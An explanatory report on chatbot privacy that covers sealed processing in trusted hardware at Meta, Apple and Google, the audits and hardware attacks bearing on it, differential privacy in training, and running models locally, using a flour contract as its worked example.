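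In November 2025 OpenAI put "client-side encryption" for ChatGPT messages on its long-term roadmap. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) pointed out that this could mean that OpenAI would never process readable messages on its servers, or only that it would encrypt the saved history afterwards. Encrypting only the history would protect old chats from a breach but still let OpenAI read each new one. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer individuals a chatbot with sealed processing.

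### What outsiders have been able to check

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found over 12 weeks, of which eight were of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

Several of the serious flaws would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's checks still passed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after it had taken the software's fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used one to load code that copied every message. The attestation also lacked the phone's random number, so an attacker who broke into one sealed machine could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

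Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It chose to leave the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in Meta's implementation, not the basic idea, but that other companies were likely to make similar mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt any sealed service that hasn't had a comparable review.

A second firm reviewed the summary feature in 2025 (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). Christakis and Swire report that the firm spent 115 person-days on the review and confirmed from the source code that the service kept no messages. Both reviews predate Incognito Chat by months. They are good evidence about the foundations that the summary feature and the chatbot share, but weaker evidence about the chatbot itself, which adds web search.

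Outsiders also can't see the models Meta runs or their standing instructions. Meta gives eligible researchers access to the programs but logs only fingerprints of the models and instructions. Researchers can therefore confirm that Meta hasn't secretly swapped a model, but they can't read the instructions that influence what the model puts in a web search. Trail of Bits adds that researchers still can't fully rebuild the published software from its source code, so they can't easily confirm that the two match.

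Apple makes its software public and gives researchers access to live servers in a special mode. Without using these tools, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the system's software on Apple devices and found a way to send their own queries, which they used to benchmark Apple's model. Ernst & Young's report for Apple (2026) covers controls over how Apple sets up the servers, for the year to April 2026.

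NCC Group reviewed Google's system in 2025 and concluded that it strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data unless Google as a whole decided to expose it. That is a large exception for users who worry about Google itself.

Users can also do a little checking. WhatsApp has an option, off by default, that lets them export a record of what their phone sent to Private Processing, along with the attestation and Cloudflare's signature. Few people will read such a file, but a journalist could collect hundreds and compare them with the log.

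### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, patterns in the traffic helped them work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with one of these signing keys can produce a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection.

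The attack requires physical access to the server and administrator control over its software. AMD and Intel responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That is a reasonable answer for a company worried about an intruder in a guarded data centre, but less reassuring when the possible attacker owns the data centre. In the blog post *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that these systems rest on "shaky foundations, especially against adversaries as powerful as Meta themselves".

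Meta has made such an attack harder to use. It publishes a list of the processors that phones should trust, so a key stolen from a chip bought elsewhere won't work. Its routing also makes it difficult for an insider who has tampered with a server to choose whose chats to read. If one server in 1,000 had been tampered with, the flour merchant would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it in each session and about a 2% chance over 20 sessions (1 − 0.999²⁰).

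Other attacks work through software. Some infer secrets from side effects, such as which parts of a shared memory cache a program uses, and AMD excludes certain such attacks from its guarantees as well. Others exploit flaws in old firmware, the low-level software on the chip. Manufacturers can fix these flaws, but the fix helps only if phones reject machines that haven't installed it. In 2022, vulnerable Intel machines still passed as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Meta's app now sets a minimum firmware version, and the company says it would consider switching Private Processing off if a flaw had no fix.

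A determined provider could probably still break into its own sealed machines. But it would have to do so deliberately and secretly, with the help of skilled staff, whereas on an ordinary service a misconfigured filter can put millions of chats into a training set by accident. Sealed processing protects well against mistakes, curious employees and later changes of policy, which seem the more likely dangers for most users. It also leaves no stored transcripts for a court to demand.

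### What sealed processing costs

Providers lose much of their ability to watch for abuse. Meta's safety classifiers run inside the sealed area, where they can block an answer or temporarily block a user who keeps trying, but Meta never learns what the person asked. Christakis and Swire expect these classifiers to miss ambiguous requests, role-play that hides a real intention, and manipulation spread over many messages. They also expect fewer reports to the police. Several lawsuits accuse chatbot companies of ignoring signs that a user was dangerous or suicidal, and a company that can't read conversations will find it easier to argue that it didn't know.

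OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to spot misuse across a business customer's related requests. It would be hard to combine with Meta's design, which keeps nothing and doesn't identify the user. The phone could store the request history and submit it for checking, but someone planning harm could delete it.

Debugging is also slower, because Meta's engineers can't log in to a sealed machine in service, and the machine exports only types of log message that Meta has approved in advance. If the chatbot gets clause 9 of a contract wrong, nobody at Meta can look up the conversation to see why.

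Meta can't learn from the conversations either. Christakis and Swire suggest it will rely on other training data and on users who report bad answers. Reporting an answer sends that exchange to Meta in readable form, much as a thumbs-down does on an ordinary chatbot. A third option is federated learning, in which phones calculate small updates to a model and send only those, though Meta hasn't said it plans to use it.

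Users lose features too. Incognito Chat handled only text when Meta announced it, and it can't remember earlier conversations. In principle a phone could store that memory and send the relevant parts with each question, so the lack of memory seems easier to fix than the loss of monitoring.

The effect on speed appears modest. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, reported in 2024 that the protection on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed language models by less than 7% on typical requests. Large models are harder to protect because they must be split across several chips, and H100s don't encrypt data moving directly between them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13. Meta argues that the link between chips is very fast and that nobody sells equipment to intercept it, but this is weaker protection than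 encryption. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the link.

### Training with a limit on what leaks

Differential privacy allows a provider to train on chats but limits how much any one record can affect the result. Suppose *D* is a set of training records and *D′* is the same set without the flour contract. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models,

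Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. At ε = 0.1, including the contract can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, at ε = 2 about 7.4 times, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times. The other number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

The training software calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of contracts, but mostly not a formula that appears in only one.

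The definition limits how well tests such as the one with 1,000 codes can do. In that test, a planted code ranks first by luck 0.1% of the time. If the code appeared in one record and ε was 2, it could rank first at most 0.74% of the time, whatever test was used. Unlike a filter for names, the limit also covers ideas, because it applies to everything the model could learn from the record.

But the protection weakens quickly when the same information appears in more than one record. If the code appeared in three records, the effective ε would be 6 and the limit would rise to about 40%. If the owner pasted 20 drafts of the contract into 20 chats, the guarantee would offer almost no protection. The provider could protect the owner much better by treating all of one person's chats as a single record, but this would require more noise or many more users.

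Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much usefulness a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch with ε at most 2 and δ at most about one in ten billion. The guarantee covers each 1,024-token sequence separately, and a long contract would span several. When Google gave the model 50 tokens from its training text, it found no sign that the model could continue with the next 50. But Google judged that such methods produce models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier, and compared VaultGemma's performance with that of GPT-2, from 2019. A leading chatbot company seems unlikely to accept that loss for a whole model. The loss would probably be much smaller if the company trained the model normally on other text and used differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on chats.

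Differential privacy also does not stop the provider from reading prompts. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* notes that it addresses memorisation but is less secure than end-to-end encryption. Users cannot work out ε from a finished model, so they have to trust the provider's training software or an auditor who has inspected it. Sealed machines could help, since a phone could confirm that the program receiving a chat was the published one that adds the noise. Google already uses this combination to find new words that people type on its phone keyboard.

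### Running a model on one's own computer

The owner could avoid most of these questions by running a downloaded model on a laptop. The contract would never reach a provider, so the owner would not have to rely on a setting, log or chip maker to protect it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider AI features that run entirely on a device less concerning than those that need a company's server. dkg calls local processing the baseline for privacy.

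| Arrangement | Who could read the flour contract | Could it affect a later model? | Main drawback for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account with training off | The provider's staff and contractors, in some cases | Only through an exception or a fault | Has to trust the provider's promise |
| Sealed processing | Nobody, barring an attack or a revealing web search | Not if the published software is running | Fewer features and no memory |
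| Differentially private training | The provider | Yes, but only within a set limit | A weaker model |
| The owner's own computer | Anyone who can get into that computer | No, unless the owner shares it | Needs suitable hardware and usually a weaker model |

Memory is the main constraint on running a model on your own computer. A model with 30 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes. A smaller model can probably explain a termination clause well enough, but it may miss a subtle conflict between two clauses that a larger one would catch. The computer's owner also has to keep it secure and check that the app running the model doesn't send chats elsewhere or back them up online.

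Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy and found that 92% concerned either memorisation or cryptographic protection against leaked chats. They think researchers have neglected simpler measures. They recommend removing private details on the user's own device and dividing work between a local model and a remote one, and say both already work. A small model on the owner's laptop could replace the companies' names with "Buyer" and "Seller", cut out the pricing formula, and send only the termination clause to a stronger chatbot. This would work well for the question the owner asked. But if the owner wanted to know whether the formula was fair, it would have to stay in the prompt, and the owner would again have to choose between a weaker model at home and a stronger one on somebody else's server.
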